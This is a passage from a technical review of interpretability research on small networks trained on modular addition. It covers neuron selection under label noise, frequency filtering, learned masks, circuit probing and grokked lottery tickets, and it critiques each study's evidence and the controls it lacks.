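Doshi and colleagues tested the division between neurons on modular addition itself, by giving a network random labels to memorise. Their perceptron has 500 squaring neurons and adds modulo 97. They trained it on half of the 9,409 pairs, with 35% of the training labels (about 1,650) replaced by random ones. Without weight decay, the network learned nearly all the training labels, including the wrong ones, and still answered nearly all test pairs correctly. On pairs with a wrong label, its scores peaked at that label, with a lower peak at the true sum.

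The neurons fell into two groups, one with high IPR (close to a single frequency) and one with low IPR. The researchers removed neurons one at a time, in both orders. When they started with the lowest IPR, the network reproduced fewer and fewer of the wrong labels while test accuracy stayed high. Overall training accuracy levelled off near 65%, the share of training labels that were correct. When they started with the highest IPR, test accuracy fell and the network went on reproducing the wrong labels. Because each order of removal destroyed a different ability, the two results can't be explained by one ability being more fragile than the other.

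Weight decay changed how much there was to prune. With moderate weight decay, the network learned only some of the wrong labels, and removing the periodic, high-IPR neurons made it reproduce more of them. The low-IPR neurons had evidently memorised those labels but had been outweighed by the periodic neurons. With strong weight decay, almost no low-IPR neurons remained, and removing the periodic neurons brought back very few wrong labels. Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's activity, left the low-IPR neurons in place but gave them smaller multipliers, in effect pruning them gradually during training.

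The losses show that the periodic and low-IPR neurons do not have fully separate roles. In the network without weight decay, removing low-IPR neurons sometimes raised the test loss, even though accuracy stayed high. Doshi and colleagues explain that these neurons also cancel unwanted terms left over by the periodic ones. Those terms rarely change which answer scores highest, so they have little effect on accuracy.

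Doshi and colleagues also argue that all the generalising neurons compute the sum together, even though each one has a recognisable wave. In networks with 500 to 10,000 neurons, the number they had to keep grew with width, but less than proportionally. Greedy pruning in Sager and colleagues' perceptrons, however, left circuits of almost the same size at two very different widths. Removing neurons in order of IPR isn't designed to find a small set whose phases balance, so the growth doesn't prove that wider networks need more neurons.

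### Selecting neurons under heavy label noise

Liu and Lu made the test much harder. They used perceptrons with one hidden layer of 17 to 4,097 ReLU neurons at p = 113. Half of the pairs, about 6,380, went into training, 20% into validation and 30% into testing. Up to 80% of the training labels were wrong, and the labels in the other two sets were all correct. With 80% wrong, about 1,280 training pairs had the right answer, a tenth of the whole addition table.

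Once a network was wide enough to fit every label, widening it further generally improved test accuracy. At the highest noise levels, however, the networks made poor raw predictions, and the question was whether they contained better subnetworks.

Liu and Lu ranked all the neurons by score. For every possible k, they kept the k highest-scoring neurons and measured validation accuracy. The k with the highest accuracy gave the generalising subnetwork. To get the memorising subnetwork, they started from the bottom of the ranking and added neurons until the set reproduced a chosen share of the wrong labels.

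They tried two scores. One was the IPR of the neuron's outgoing weights. The other, neuron strength, does not assume that waves matter. If u and v are a neuron's lists of weights from a and b, and w is its list of weights to the answers, its strength is

max|w| × ReLU(max|u| + max|v|)

which is a ceiling on what the neuron could contribute to any score. A neuron whose largest weights are 0.5 from a, 0.4 from b and 2 to the answers has a strength of 1.8.

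For addition, the two scores were highly correlated and worked about equally well. In sufficiently wide networks, the generalising and memorising subnetworks had no neurons in common, as Doshi and colleagues' results would suggest. As label noise increased, fewer neurons had high scores and the generalising subnetwork shrank. Selecting neurons improved test accuracy, especially when the noise was light, but it did not restore good accuracy in the networks trained with the most wrong labels.

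### One neuron with two functions

Frequency filtering changes every neuron's weights but removes no neurons. For each neuron, Liu and Lu found the strongest frequency in its outgoing weights. They kept that frequency in all three of the neuron's weight lists and deleted the others. The deleted parts form a second network, the residual, which they tested separately.

Removing frequencies can succeed where a mask fails. Suppose, for example, that p is 113 and a neuron's outgoing weight to answer c is cos(wc), except that the weight to answer 7 is larger by 1. The cosine is useful for addition, while the extra weight helps the network reproduce a training pair mislabelled as 7.

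A mask over neurons can only keep this whole list or delete it. In a Fourier transform where each coefficient is an average over the 113 answers, the cosine gives two coefficients of size 0.5. The extra weight is a spike at one position, which contains every frequency equally, so it gives 113 coefficients of size 1/113, or about 0.009. The filter keeps only the cosine's two coefficients, so it keeps the entire cosine and 2/113 of the spike.

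| Treatment | Size of the wave | Extra weight at answer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Mask keeps the neuron | 1 | 1 |
| Mask removes the neuron | 0 | 0 |
| Filter | About 1 | 0.018 |

A mask over neurons can separate the rule from the memorized data only if different neurons store them, as was largely the case in Doshi and colleagues' network. If every neuron is like the one in this example, no choice of neurons to remove will separate them.

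The filter still works when the wave is a minor part of the neuron. Suppose the wave accounts for 20% of the squared outgoing weights and random residue for the other 80%. The residue is spread over 56 frequencies, with about 1.4% of the total at each, so the wave's frequency is still clearly the strongest. After filtering, the wave accounts for about 93% of what is left. The IPR of the unfiltered neuron would be only about 0.04, not far above that of random weights. Ranking by IPR would put this neuron near the bottom, so selection would probably discard it, even though the filter could have recovered its wave.

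### What filtering recovered

With 80% wrong labels, frequency filtering gave Liu and Lu's perceptrons near-perfect test accuracy. The residual network still reproduced many of the wrong labels but contributed little on test pairs. Filtering also helped on modular subtraction and in networks with squaring neurons, whose test accuracy had stopped improving with width. It tended to raise test accuracy even in networks trained entirely on correct labels, particularly wide ones.

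Neuron selection helped much less, even though it used the validation set's correct labels to decide how many neurons to keep, while the filter used no labels. Filtering the selected neurons improved accuracy further, but it remained well below the accuracy from filtering the full network. Liu and Lu conclude that the structure for addition is spread across the network and entangled with memorisation.

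Averaging could explain why the discarded neurons matter. If their filtered waves have the right phases, their combined contribution to the correct answer grows in proportion to the number of neurons, while the leftover noise grows only with its square root. If all the neurons were equally good, keeping a quarter of them would halve the signal-to-noise ratio.

The comparison doesn't prove that addition needs all the neurons, because Liu and Lu chose each subnetwork for its accuracy before filtering, and a different set might have been more accurate after filtering. They also selected neurons from a fixed ranking. In Sager and colleagues' equalised networks, greedy pruning found far smaller circuits than ranking by size did, so a better search might narrow the gap here too.

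Liu and Lu also tried filtering on a transformer trained with wrong labels. They kept the 20 strongest frequencies in its unembedding matrix and deleted the others.

| Accuracy | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs with correct labels | 100% | 98.1% |
| Training pairs with wrong labels | 100% | 36.8% |
| Test pairs | 76.8% | 87.8% |

This separation is much weaker than the one in the perceptrons. The method was also cruder, because it filtered one matrix and left the neurons unchanged. Twenty frequencies can still reproduce about 35% of the height of a spike at one answer, compared with 1.8% for a single frequency, so it is unsurprising that many memorised labels survived. Liu and Lu describe the result as preliminary.

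### Whether the filter supplies the answer

Filtering by frequency relies on already knowing that modular addition can be computed with waves. The filter may therefore put the algorithm into the network, as the trigonometric projection put it into the lookup table. Liu and Lu acknowledge that their method depends on prior knowledge of the task.

The lookup-table problem is less serious for the filter because it acts on weights, not scores. It forces each neuron's three lists to share a frequency but does not adjust their phases. In a random network, the filtered waves would have unrelated phases, so their contributions to the right answer would mostly cancel. In the trained networks, the phases approximately satisfied φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂, though less closely with more noise, and this agreement must come from training.

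It is less clear whether the network had learned the rule but its outputs did not show it, as Liu and Lu believe, or whether the filter amplified a faint trace of the rule. One way to check is to apply the same filter to networks that have only memorised their training data, such as those early in training or trained on completely random labels. If their test accuracy stayed near chance, Liu and Lu's interpretation would be much stronger.

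*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) partly answers the objection by deriving the waves from the training data. For a fixed *a*, the correct answers shift every *b* by *a* places around the circle. The Fourier waves are the patterns that each of these shifts only multiplies by a constant. When the weights are small, the equations for training a one-hidden-layer perceptron therefore separate into one set per frequency. A researcher could work out these waves before looking inside any network. Wang and colleagues used the same approach to predict a frequency for another operation, XOR, and then observed it in trained networks.

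Their analysis also suggests why a rule can survive so many wrong labels. If a share α of the labels is random, the systematic push towards the waves is multiplied by 1 − α, so a fifth of it remains at 80% noise. The random labels also add errors, but these average to zero. In their experiments with 10% noise, the neurons that grew were mostly close to a single frequency, and almost all of that growth came from correctly labelled pairs.

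The waves are hard to see in the wrong coordinates. Multiplication modulo a prime becomes addition if each nonzero number is written as a power of a suitable base. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so 2 × 6 is 3² × 3³ = 3⁵, which is 5. A wave over the exponents looks irregular when the numbers are in their usual order. Liu and Lu therefore found no noticeable improvement on multiplication when they selected neurons by IPR, but test accuracy improved significantly when they selected them by strength, which ignores the order.

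The filter also keeps only one frequency per neuron, but training does not guarantee that one is enough. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a single-neuron network can train on the task without settling on a single frequency. Wide networks may behave differently, but ReLU neurons in trained transformers often carry a useful second frequency, which the filter would delete. Filtering usually improved accuracy in Liu and Lu's perceptrons anyway, so the second frequency can't have been essential for choosing the right answers there.

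Liu and Lu point out that the outputs of the filtered network and the residual network don't add up to the original network's output, even though their weights do, because the neurons are nonlinear. If the wave contributes 1 to a ReLU neuron's input and the residual contributes −1, the full neuron outputs 0, but the filtered neuron outputs 1 and the residual neuron outputs 0. The filtered network's accuracy therefore shows that the waves in the trained weights are enough for addition, but not how much of the full network's output comes from them.

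## Learning a mask over frozen weights

Liu and Lu selected neurons from a fixed ranking, and greedy pruning can't restore a neuron it has removed. A learned mask has neither restriction, because gradient descent adjusts all the mask's entries together while the weights stay frozen. But learning a mask is itself a kind of training, so when it produces a subnetwork that adds correctly, the frozen weights may already have contained the rule, or the search may have assembled the rule from them.

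### How gradient descent trains a yes-or-no choice

Gradient descent can't adjust a zero-or-one mask entry directly, so most methods give each weight or neuron an adjustable score and compute the mask from the scores.

In a method called continuous sparsification, a part with score s has the mask entry

σ(βs) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βs))

which always lies between 0 and 1. The number β controls how sharp the choice is, and it grows during the search. A score of 0.1 gives an entry of 0.52 when β is 1 and almost exactly 1 when β is 200. A score of −0.1 gives 0.48 and then almost exactly 0. By the end nearly all the entries are close to zero or one, so rounding them changes little. The search minimises

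task loss + λ Σ σ(βs)

where the sum is roughly the number of parts kept and λ sets the price of keeping one.

In a toy example of one update, an output should be −0.2, and two frozen weights, 0.8 and −0.2, lead into it from neurons that each have an activity of 1. The best mask keeps only the weight of −0.2. Both scores start at 0 and β is 1, so both mask entries are 0.5 and the output is 0.3, which is 0.5 too high. If the loss is half the squared error, each score's gradient is the error times the weight times the slope of σ, which is 0.25 here. The gradients are 0.1 for the weight of 0.8 and −0.025 for the weight of −0.2, so a step size of 1 changes the scores to −0.1 and 0.025. The mask entries are still close to 0.5, but at β = 200 the same scores would give entries of about 0 and 0.993.

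The penalty adds λ/4 to both gradients. If λ is 0.04, the new scores are −0.11 and 0.015, and the search still favours the right weight. If λ is above 0.1, both scores fall, and the search begins to remove a weight that the output depends on.

Edge-popup, the method that Ramanujan and colleagues used on random image networks, needs no penalty because the experimenter fixes the share of weights to keep. Its update treats every weight as if it were in use, including those outside the top-scoring share:

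s ← s − α × (∂L/∂I) × Z × w

Here α is the step size, ∂L/∂I is how fast the loss rises with the input I of the receiving neuron, Z is the activity of the sending neuron and w is the frozen weight. In the toy case, if the mask can keep only one weight, and the weights of 0.8 and −0.2 have scores of 0.50 and 0.45, the output is 0.8, which is too high by 1. With a step size of 0.1, the scores become 0.42 and 0.47. The weight of −0.2 then replaces the weight of 0.8 because its score is higher. The output is now correct, so the updates stop. The score of the −0.2 weight rose while that weight was switched off, which would not happen with an exact gradient.

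In a third approach, Zhou and colleagues give each weight a probability of being on, sample a new mask from these probabilities each time the network runs, and adjust the probabilities through training.

### Masking a network that had memorised

Minegishi and colleagues applied edge-popup to their perceptron for addition modulo 67, which they trained on 40% of the pairs, or about 884. They started from weights that had memorised these pairs and continued in three ways: ordinary training with weight decay, edge-popup with the weights frozen, and both together. The table gives the average test accuracy and its spread.

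| Continued training | Epoch 600 | Epoch 1,000 | Epoch 1,400 | Epoch 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 53% ± 31 | 95% ± 3 | 100% | 100% |
| Mask only | 68% ± 19 | 80% ± 17 | 84% ± 16 | 92% ± 6 |
| Mask and weight decay | 82% ± 4 | 96% ± 1 | 99% | 100% |

Masking alone therefore turned a memorising network into one that got 92% of unseen sums right, compared with 1.5% for guessing. The masked network still got about 106 of some 1,327 sums wrong, while ordinary training had already reached 100% by epoch 1,400. Minegishi and colleagues describe the combination of mask and weight decay as the fastest of the three. Its lead was clear at epoch 600 but had shrunk to one percentage point by epoch 1,000.

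The mask can't have scored 92% on the test pairs by storing their answers. A mask over the weights has enough capacity to store the whole addition table, but the search used only the training pairs. The dataset also includes each pair in only one order, so 5 + 3 could not be in the training set while 3 + 5 was in the test set. The weights the mask kept must therefore implement a fairly general rule.

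Minegishi and colleagues conclude that finding a good structure is enough to move a network from memorising to generalising, without any weight updates. The kept weights stay the same, but setting the rest to zero is a large change to the network, similar to what weight decay does during the cleanup phase of grokking. Their other evidence on structure is weak. They treat the masked network as a graph and find that its wiring changes much as it does in ordinary grokking, but one of the measures, the clustering coefficient, moved only from 0.733 to 0.719, with a spread of about 0.3.

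### Whether the search found the rule or built it

This result could mean that the memorising network already contained the general solution, and the mask removed the weights that obscured it. It could also mean that the search for a mask built the solution by choosing among the frozen weights.

The best evidence for a latent solution comes from another perceptron. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer of 256 ReLU neurons to add modulo 97, using 30% of the pairs. Swaroop saved each network when its training accuracy first reached 99%, at which point its accuracy on unseen pairs was zero. For every neuron, Swaroop then recorded the strongest frequency of its weights from a, and the phase of the strongest wave in each of its three weight lists. Swaroop used those numbers to build a new network out of perfect waves of equal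 size. The new network got 85% of the unseen pairs right, on average over 15 runs.

The same procedure on random weights gave about 1%, which is chance. The waves alone can't supply the answer, because the phases have to fit together, and it was training that had made them fit. (The best results came from square waves on the input side, which jump between a high and a low value. Swaroop found that the trained ReLU neurons had input weights of nearly this shape instead of smooth cosines.)

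This is close to a test that was missing from Liu and Lu's work on their frequency filter, and the result weakens their evidence. If waves taken from a network that has only memorised can be used to add, then high accuracy after filtering doesn't show that the network had learned the rule in any usable form. The sizes of the waves also support this conclusion. When Swaroop kept each neuron's learned size and offset, accuracy at this early stage was between 37% and 63% across different levels of label noise, compared with 67% to 86% when all the waves were made equal. The frequencies and phases were largely in place, but the network had not yet given the useful neurons the right strengths.

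Swaroop's result makes it likely that there was a generalising subnetwork for Minegishi and colleagues' search to find. It doesn't prove that deleting weights would have been enough, because a mask can't turn irregular weights into a perfect wave. Minegishi and colleagues' timings also suggest that such a subnetwork existed. In their main runs, test accuracy changed most between epochs 16,000 and 20,000, but in the masking experiment weight decay took the memorised network to 95% test accuracy within 1,000 epochs. Unless the two set-ups differed in some other way, the starting weights must have been close to generalising.

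The case for the second reading is that a weight mask has ample freedom to make a rough cosine from random numbers. In Minegishi and colleagues' perceptron, the signal passes through a 500-dimensional embedding, so a neuron's effective weight from an input number is a sum of 500 products. With 48 neurons, there are 67 × 48 = 3,216 effective weights and 57,500 mask entries in the two matrices that produce them, or about 18 yes-or-no choices for each effective weight. Strong tickets in random image networks show that searches over masks can succeed in practice.

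Random layers can also support modular addition without being trained. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) froze the inner layers of a transformer at their random starting values and trained only the embedding and unembedding. Test accuracy on modular addition reached 100%, and the trained embeddings formed circles, as they do in fully trained networks. Training only the embedding gave 1.2% accuracy, and training only the unembedding gave 0.4%. The random inner layers could evidently combine the angles, but the embedding and unembedding had to be trained to produce the waves. A mask over a random embedding might also produce them.

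Running edge-popup on the same perceptron at its random starting weights, or on a copy that had memorised random labels, would help to separate the two readings. If those searches also reached about 92%, the memorised weights would explain little of the result. Minegishi and colleagues report no such runs. They also report no Fourier analysis of the masked network, so it isn't certain that the network used the trigonometric algorithm. The most likely explanation on present evidence is a mixture of the two readings, in which training had roughly aligned the waves and the search strengthened them relative to everything else.

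The masked network is a poor guide to what the memorising network computed. The memorising network failed on the unseen pairs, so a subnetwork that gets most of them right must disagree with it on most of them.

### Searching for a named quantity

Researchers can also train a mask to find one step of a computation instead of the final answer. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) proposed a method for this and tested it on one-layer transformers with four attention heads and 512 neurons, which calculated modulo 113.

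Circuit probing starts with a guess that the network computes some intermediate quantity, such as a². It uses continuous sparsification to train a mask over the units of one block, either the attention or the neuron layer, with the weights frozen. The loss depends on the block's outputs, not the network's answers. It falls when those outputs point in similar directions for inputs with the same value of a² and in different directions for inputs with different values. A penalty on the number of units kept favours small masks.

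To check the result, the researchers pick one masked output at random for each value of the quantity and classify every other output by its nearest example. If the masked block computes a², one example per value should be enough to classify the rest correctly. They then invert the mask, which deletes the circuit and keeps everything else, and measure how far the full network's accuracy falls.

In the first experiment, the transformer learned a² − b² mod 113. It could compute this by squaring both numbers and subtracting, or by multiplying a + b by a − b. The table shows the results for the attention block.

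| Quantity | Accuracy of the probe | Network's accuracy after deletion | Share of parameters in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| a² | 99% | 0.8% | 53.3% |
| −b² | 99% | 0.9% | 53.5% |
| a + b | 1% | 100% | 0% |
| a − b | 1% | 100% | 0% |

The network evidently squares the numbers. For a + b and a − b, the search found no weights that helped enough to offset the penalty for keeping them, so it returned an empty mask. Two other tests support this conclusion. Replacing the part of the activity that represented a² with its value from a different input changed the answer to match in 98% of cases, while doing the same for a + b worked in 1%. The trained network also learned to compute a² alone faster than an untrained network did, but was slower to learn a + b.

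These empty masks help show whether a search creates a circuit or finds one that already exists. Edge-popup selected individual weights, which gave it enormous freedom. Circuit probing selects whole units, and it could not assemble a + b from a network that did not need the sum, even though both inputs were available. Its positive results are therefore easier to trust.

However, each circuit it found took up more than half of the block's parameters, so the circuits were not sparse and the two must overlap. Deleting any half of an attention block might ruin a network. When Lepori and colleagues later applied the method to the language model GPT-2, they controlled for this by deleting the same number of random units from outside the circuit, which did no harm. That control is impossible when the circuit fills more than half the block.

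A second experiment came nearer to separating circuits. One transformer learned two tasks that both needed a mod 29, while one also needed b mod 31 and the other c mod 23. Deleting the circuit for a left under 4% accuracy on both tasks. Deleting the circuit for b left 3.2% on the task that used it and 28.1% on the other, and deleting the circuit for c left 4.8% and 48%, respectively. Deleting b or c therefore did more damage to the task that used it, but still badly damaged the other. The researchers got this result by deleting only within the one weight matrix where the circuits were mostly distinct.

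### The circuit for a quantity the network didn't use

Lepori and colleagues also used circuit probing to follow grokking. They trained the same kind of transformer on a² + b mod 113, using a third of the pairs. Test accuracy rose slowly until epoch 10,000 and then climbed to nearly 100% by epoch 17,500. The probe's accuracy on a² increased throughout and passed 90% before epoch 10,000, so the network had built most of its squaring circuit before test accuracy rose sharply. This matches what Nanda and colleagues found for addition, but their method required knowing the whole algorithm, while circuit probing required only a guess about one quantity.

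By contrast, an ordinary linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a quantity from a network's activity, could read a² perfectly almost from the start. Any activity that identifies a also determines a², so the probe can learn the squares by itself, and its success is weak evidence about what the network does.

As a control, the researchers searched for b², which this task never requires. Linear and nonlinear probes read it with 100% accuracy, while circuit probing scored 54.9%. Chance is 50% because two numbers share each nonzero square. For example, 4 and 109 both square to 16 mod 113. The classifier holds one example for each square, so it can recognise about half the numbers by their identity, even if the network hasn't squared anything. A score of 54.9% means the masked block hardly ever treated b and −b as the same.

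Yet deleting the b² "circuit" from the attention block destroyed the network's performance, just as deleting the a² circuit did. Lepori and colleagues don't consider this a problem, because the probe had already shown that the circuit doesn't compute b², so the effect of removing it is hard to predict.

The reply upholds the probing result but weakens the deletion test. If accuracy falls to nothing whether the deleted circuit is for a used quantity or an unused one, the fall doesn't show whether the network uses that quantity. A plausible explanation is that the mask kept units that carry b itself, which the network needs for a² + b. Replacing values instead of deleting units gave stronger evidence. Replacing a² changed the answers in the expected way increasingly often as training went on, and replacing b² never did. Lepori and colleagues also caution that the method can provide evidence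 that a network computes something, but not that it doesn't.

### Why this doesn't yet isolate the trigonometric algorithm

These masks were used to look for a named whole number, such as a² mod 113. Nobody has used them to look for cos(w(a+b)), the quantity at the centre of the trigonometric algorithm, and the current method could not identify which frequency a network uses because its loss depends only on whether two inputs share the same value. For a prime modulus, cos(w(a+b)) takes the same value for a sum and its negative, and different values otherwise, at every frequency. Searches for the frequencies k = 14 and k = 35 would therefore have the same target. To distinguish them, the loss would have to depend on how far apart the outputs are around a circle.

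No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a mask on a transformer that performs modular addition. Minegishi and colleagues retrained pruned transformers from their initial weights, but they used magnitude pruning to get the masks for these transformers. The closest case is Lepori and colleagues' transformers, which learned different sums.

### Two designs from language models

Methods for language models suggest what such a study might try. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put the mask on connections between components instead of on the components. If y is the signal that a connection carries and ỹ is the signal it would carry for a slightly altered input, the receiving component gets

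z y + (1 − z) ỹ

where z is the mask entry. For modular addition, the altered input to 3 + 5 might be 3 + 9. A removed connection then carries a realistic signal about the wrong sum instead of a zero.

The loss also differs from edge-popup's because it measures how far the subnetwork's output probabilities are from the full network's. Correcting the full network's mistakes therefore doesn't lower the loss. On a memorising network, the loss would not favour a mask that generalised.

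Edge Pruning found a circuit in GPT-2 Small for a task about who received an object. The circuit had 2.65 times fewer connections than the one found by the next-best method and matched the model just as closely. In CodeLlama-13B, a circuit with 0.04% of the connections matched the full model's performance on a logic task. The method also recovered the exact circuits of two small transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs. A similar test would be easy to set up for modular arithmetic by hiding a hand-built group of three squaring neurons in a wide network and checking whether a mask search finds it.

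Edge Pruning treats an entire layer of neurons as one component. Counted this way, a one-layer transformer like Nanda and colleagues' has only about two dozen connections, and its 512 neurons are a single unit. The method could show which attention heads matter, but not how few neurons can do the addition.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead made the weights sparse during training. They trained models to predict Python code, and after every update they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero, until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. They then trained a mask for each of 20 simple tasks, replacing removed parts with their average activity, and looked for the smallest circuit that reached a set loss. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary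 models that predicted code equally well. The circuit that decides whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark has 12 parts and 9 connections.

Sparse training needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training to reach the same ability. The masks also kept some parts that hardly mattered, which the researchers removed by hand. Pruning a finished network takes less computation but may not bring the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) trained masks over 74,160 parts of a vision transformer and concluded that pruning had made its weights more modular, but not its computation.

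For modular addition, sparse training could interfere with learning the usual algorithm, because a neuron with only a few nonzero weights can't represent a wave. Nanda and colleagues' failed runs with an ℓ1 penalty also suggest this. Gao and colleagues' method might produce a sparse network that adds in some other way, which would be interesting but wouldn't explain how an ordinarily trained network adds.

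A mask can also cover simpler components of the weight matrices, instead of individual weights or neurons. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) splits each weight matrix into a sum of such components and learns how important each one is for each input, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then draws each mask entry at random between that importance and 1. A component with an importance of 1 therefore stays fully on, while one with an importance of 0 can land anywhere from off to fully on, and the output should stay the same whichever values are drawn. This is harder to achieve than preserving the output under a single fixed mask, which can depend on a lucky combination of deletions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) extends the approach to language models. If the components of a modular addition network turned out to be its waves, a mask over them could remove frequencies as Liu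 and Lu's filter does, but researchers wouldn't have to specify the waves in advance.

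## Retraining a pruned network from its starting weights

A learned mask leaves the original network's weights in place, while rewinding a ticket resets the surviving weights to their starting values and trains them again. In modular addition, this retraining can skip most of the grokking delay, so the mask must carry over something useful from the first run. One candidate is the set of frequencies that the first network learned. Other work uses "lottery ticket" to mean a frequency with a head start in the random starting weights, and such head starts might explain why rewound tickets grok sooner.

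### Grokked tickets

Minegishi and colleagues ran these experiments on the perceptron from their mask search, which learns addition modulo 67 from 40% of the pairs. If its two output matrices are the same size as its two input matrices, it has 115,000 weights. They also used a one-layer transformer with a single attention head, a 500-dimensional embedding and 128 neurons.

The procedure trains the full network for a chosen number of epochs, deletes the smallest weights in one step (60% of them by default), then resets the remaining weights to their starting values and retrains them. The resulting subnetwork is called a grokked ticket if the weights to delete were chosen after the full network had generalised.

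They measured the delay as the ratio t_gen/t_mem, where t_mem is the time at which training accuracy passed 95% and t_gen is the time at which test accuracy did. A network that fits its training pairs at epoch 500 and generalises at epoch 20,000 has a ratio of 40. A ratio near 1 means that the network fitted its training pairs and generalised at almost the same time.

In the perceptron, the grokked ticket's test accuracy rose at almost the same time as the full network's training accuracy. Grokked tickets also generalized with less delay in the transformer, on other modular operations, and on polynomial regression, sparse parity and handwritten digits.

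In the perceptron, the ratio of t_gen to t_mem was lowest with 70% of the weights pruned. The ticket generalised more slowly with 30% pruned and failed to generalise with 90% pruned. Heavier pruning also delayed memorisation, which lowers the ratio even if the network generalises no sooner. For example, if t_gen stays at 10,000 and t_mem rises from 500 to 1,000, the ratio halves. But t_gen also fell for the grokked tickets, so delayed memorisation doesn't account for all of the improvement. The speedup applies only to the second run, since finding the mask requires training the full network until it generalises.

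These tickets are far from minimal circuits. A ticket with 70% of its weights pruned still has about 34,500. In the same architecture, two embedding dimensions and five ReLU neurons with evenly spaced phases could get every answer right. That circuit would need 288 weights, counting those into and out of the neurons and the two output dimensions. The best ticket is about 120 times as large, so these experiments provide little evidence about how small a working circuit can be.

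### When the mask has to be taken

Minegishi and colleagues also took masks every 2,000 epochs during the first run. Tickets with masks taken before about epoch 25,000 did not fully generalise, but they generalised better when the full network's test accuracy was higher at the time of pruning. Tickets with later masks generalised perfectly and with little delay.

The comparison between the early and late tickets is the most informative in the paper. The tickets had the same starting weights and number of connections, and both masks came from magnitude pruning. They differed in how much the original network had learned when it was pruned.

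To see when the mask changed most, Minegishi and colleagues compared masks 2,000 epochs apart using the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the ratio of weights kept by both masks to weights kept by at least one. If two masks each keep 40 weights and share 30 of them, they cover 50 weights in total and the distance is 1 − 30/50 = 0.4. Two unrelated masks that each keep 40% of a network would be about 0.75 apart. The distance peaked between epochs 16,000 and 20,000, when test accuracy was also changing fastest. The researchers found similar peaks in polynomial regression and sparse parity, and they conclude that structural change drives generalisation.

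The timing doesn't show that the cause runs in that direction. A magnitude mask marks which weights are largest, so any big reorganisation of the weights changes it. During the cleanup phase of grokking, weight decay shrinks the memorising weights, and many of them would drop out of the largest 40% whether or not the change in connections mattered.

### Controls for size and sparsity

A ticket has fewer connections than the full network and starts with smaller total weights, and either difference might shorten the delay. Minegishi and colleagues tested each separately.

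To control for size, all the starting weights of a full network were shrunk until its norm matched the ticket's. One version matched the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) and another the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values). If a mask keeps 40% of the weights regardless of their starting size, the L2 version multiplies every weight by √0.4, or 0.63, and the L1 version by 0.4. The ticket generalised much faster than both versions, in the perceptron and in the transformer. The L2 version is a fair match because removing 60% of a layer's random weights shrinks its typical output by about the same factor, 0.63.

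After training, all these networks had similar L2 norms but different L1 norms. The researchers take the ticket's smaller L1 norm as a sign that the weights of a good subnetwork grow stronger. But much of that difference follows from the mask. For example, 40 equal weights have an L1 norm 37% lower than 100 equal weights with the same L2 norm.

For sparsity, they gave networks the same starting weights and the same pruning rate but chose the masks before training, in four ways:

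- Random pruning ignores the weights and the data.
- SNIP multiplies each weight by its gradient, to estimate how much the loss would change without it.
- GraSP estimates how removing a weight would affect the gradients that later training depends on.
- SynFlow uses no data and keeps the weights that lie on the strongest paths from input to output.

None of these networks beat the full one, and in some cases the three designed methods did worse than random pruning. Sparsity alone therefore doesn't make a network generalise early.

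### What "good structure" might mean

After ruling out size and sparsity, Minegishi and colleagues conclude that good structure explains the ticket's advantage. They leave out the possibility that the mask carries part of the solution, which it can do because it comes from a network that has already solved the task. The scaled networks and the four early masks contain nothing from a trained network. A ticket could beat all of them because its connections are well arranged for learning in general, or because they partly record what the first network learned.

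The mask can carry the periodic structure of the trained weights, but it can't have carried answers to test pairs, because the first network never trained on them. Minegishi and colleagues plotted the masks and found periodic patterns that matched those in the weights. The masks from random pruning, SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow had no such patterns.

Suppose one dimension of the trained embedding follows a cosine over the 67 inputs, and magnitude pruning keeps the 40% of entries nearest its peaks and troughs. Those positions hold about 70% of the cosine's squared length, but only about 40% for a wave at most other frequencies and 10% for a wave at the same frequency shifted by a quarter of a period. The mask therefore favours one frequency and one phase (apart from the sign) before retraining begins, even though the remaining weights have been reset to their random starting values.

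The retrained tickets did become periodic early. To measure this, the researchers multiplied the embedding by the matrix that leads into the neurons, which gives each neuron one weight per input number. They took the Fourier transform of these weights, scaled the coefficients to add up to 1 and computed the Fourier entropy:

FE = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of coefficient i. A pure wave, with its two equal coefficients, has an entropy of log 2, or 0.69. If all 67 coefficients are equal, the entropy is log 67, or 4.2. Low entropy thus corresponds to a high IPR. The ticket's entropy fell much sooner than the full network's. By epoch 2,000 its neurons already had visible waves, while the full network's weights still looked random. The full network had clear waves by epoch 30,000.

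This makes it likely that the tickets learned the trigonometric algorithm. But a wave at k = 6 has the same entropy as one at k = 20, so entropy can't be used to tell whether the tickets had the same frequencies as the original network.

Tickets could still generalise without any weight decay, with up to 81% of their weights pruned, which fits the idea that the mask stores part of the solution. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that weight decay serves to find good structure, so a network that already has the mask no longer needs it. A simpler account is that the mask permanently removes weights that decay had already shrunk. Both accounts fit the result, and in both, much of what the ticket needs to generalise comes from the first training run.

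### The missing controls

Two standard controls would help to separate these explanations: putting the mask on fresh starting weights, and shuffling the mask. Frankle and Carbin used the first on their image networks. Minegishi and colleagues report neither. Modular addition allows a third control because the waves depend on which row of the embedding belongs to which number. Researchers could move each row's mask and starting weights to a different number chosen at random.

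| Control | What it preserves | What fast generalisation would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Same mask, fresh starting weights | The position of every connection | The mask is enough without its original starting weights |
| Mask shuffled within each layer | The starting values available and the share kept in each layer | The exact positions don't matter |
| Embedding rows moved to other numbers | Weight sizes, sparsity, the pairing of mask and weights, and the shape of the wiring | The waves in the embedding mask don't matter |

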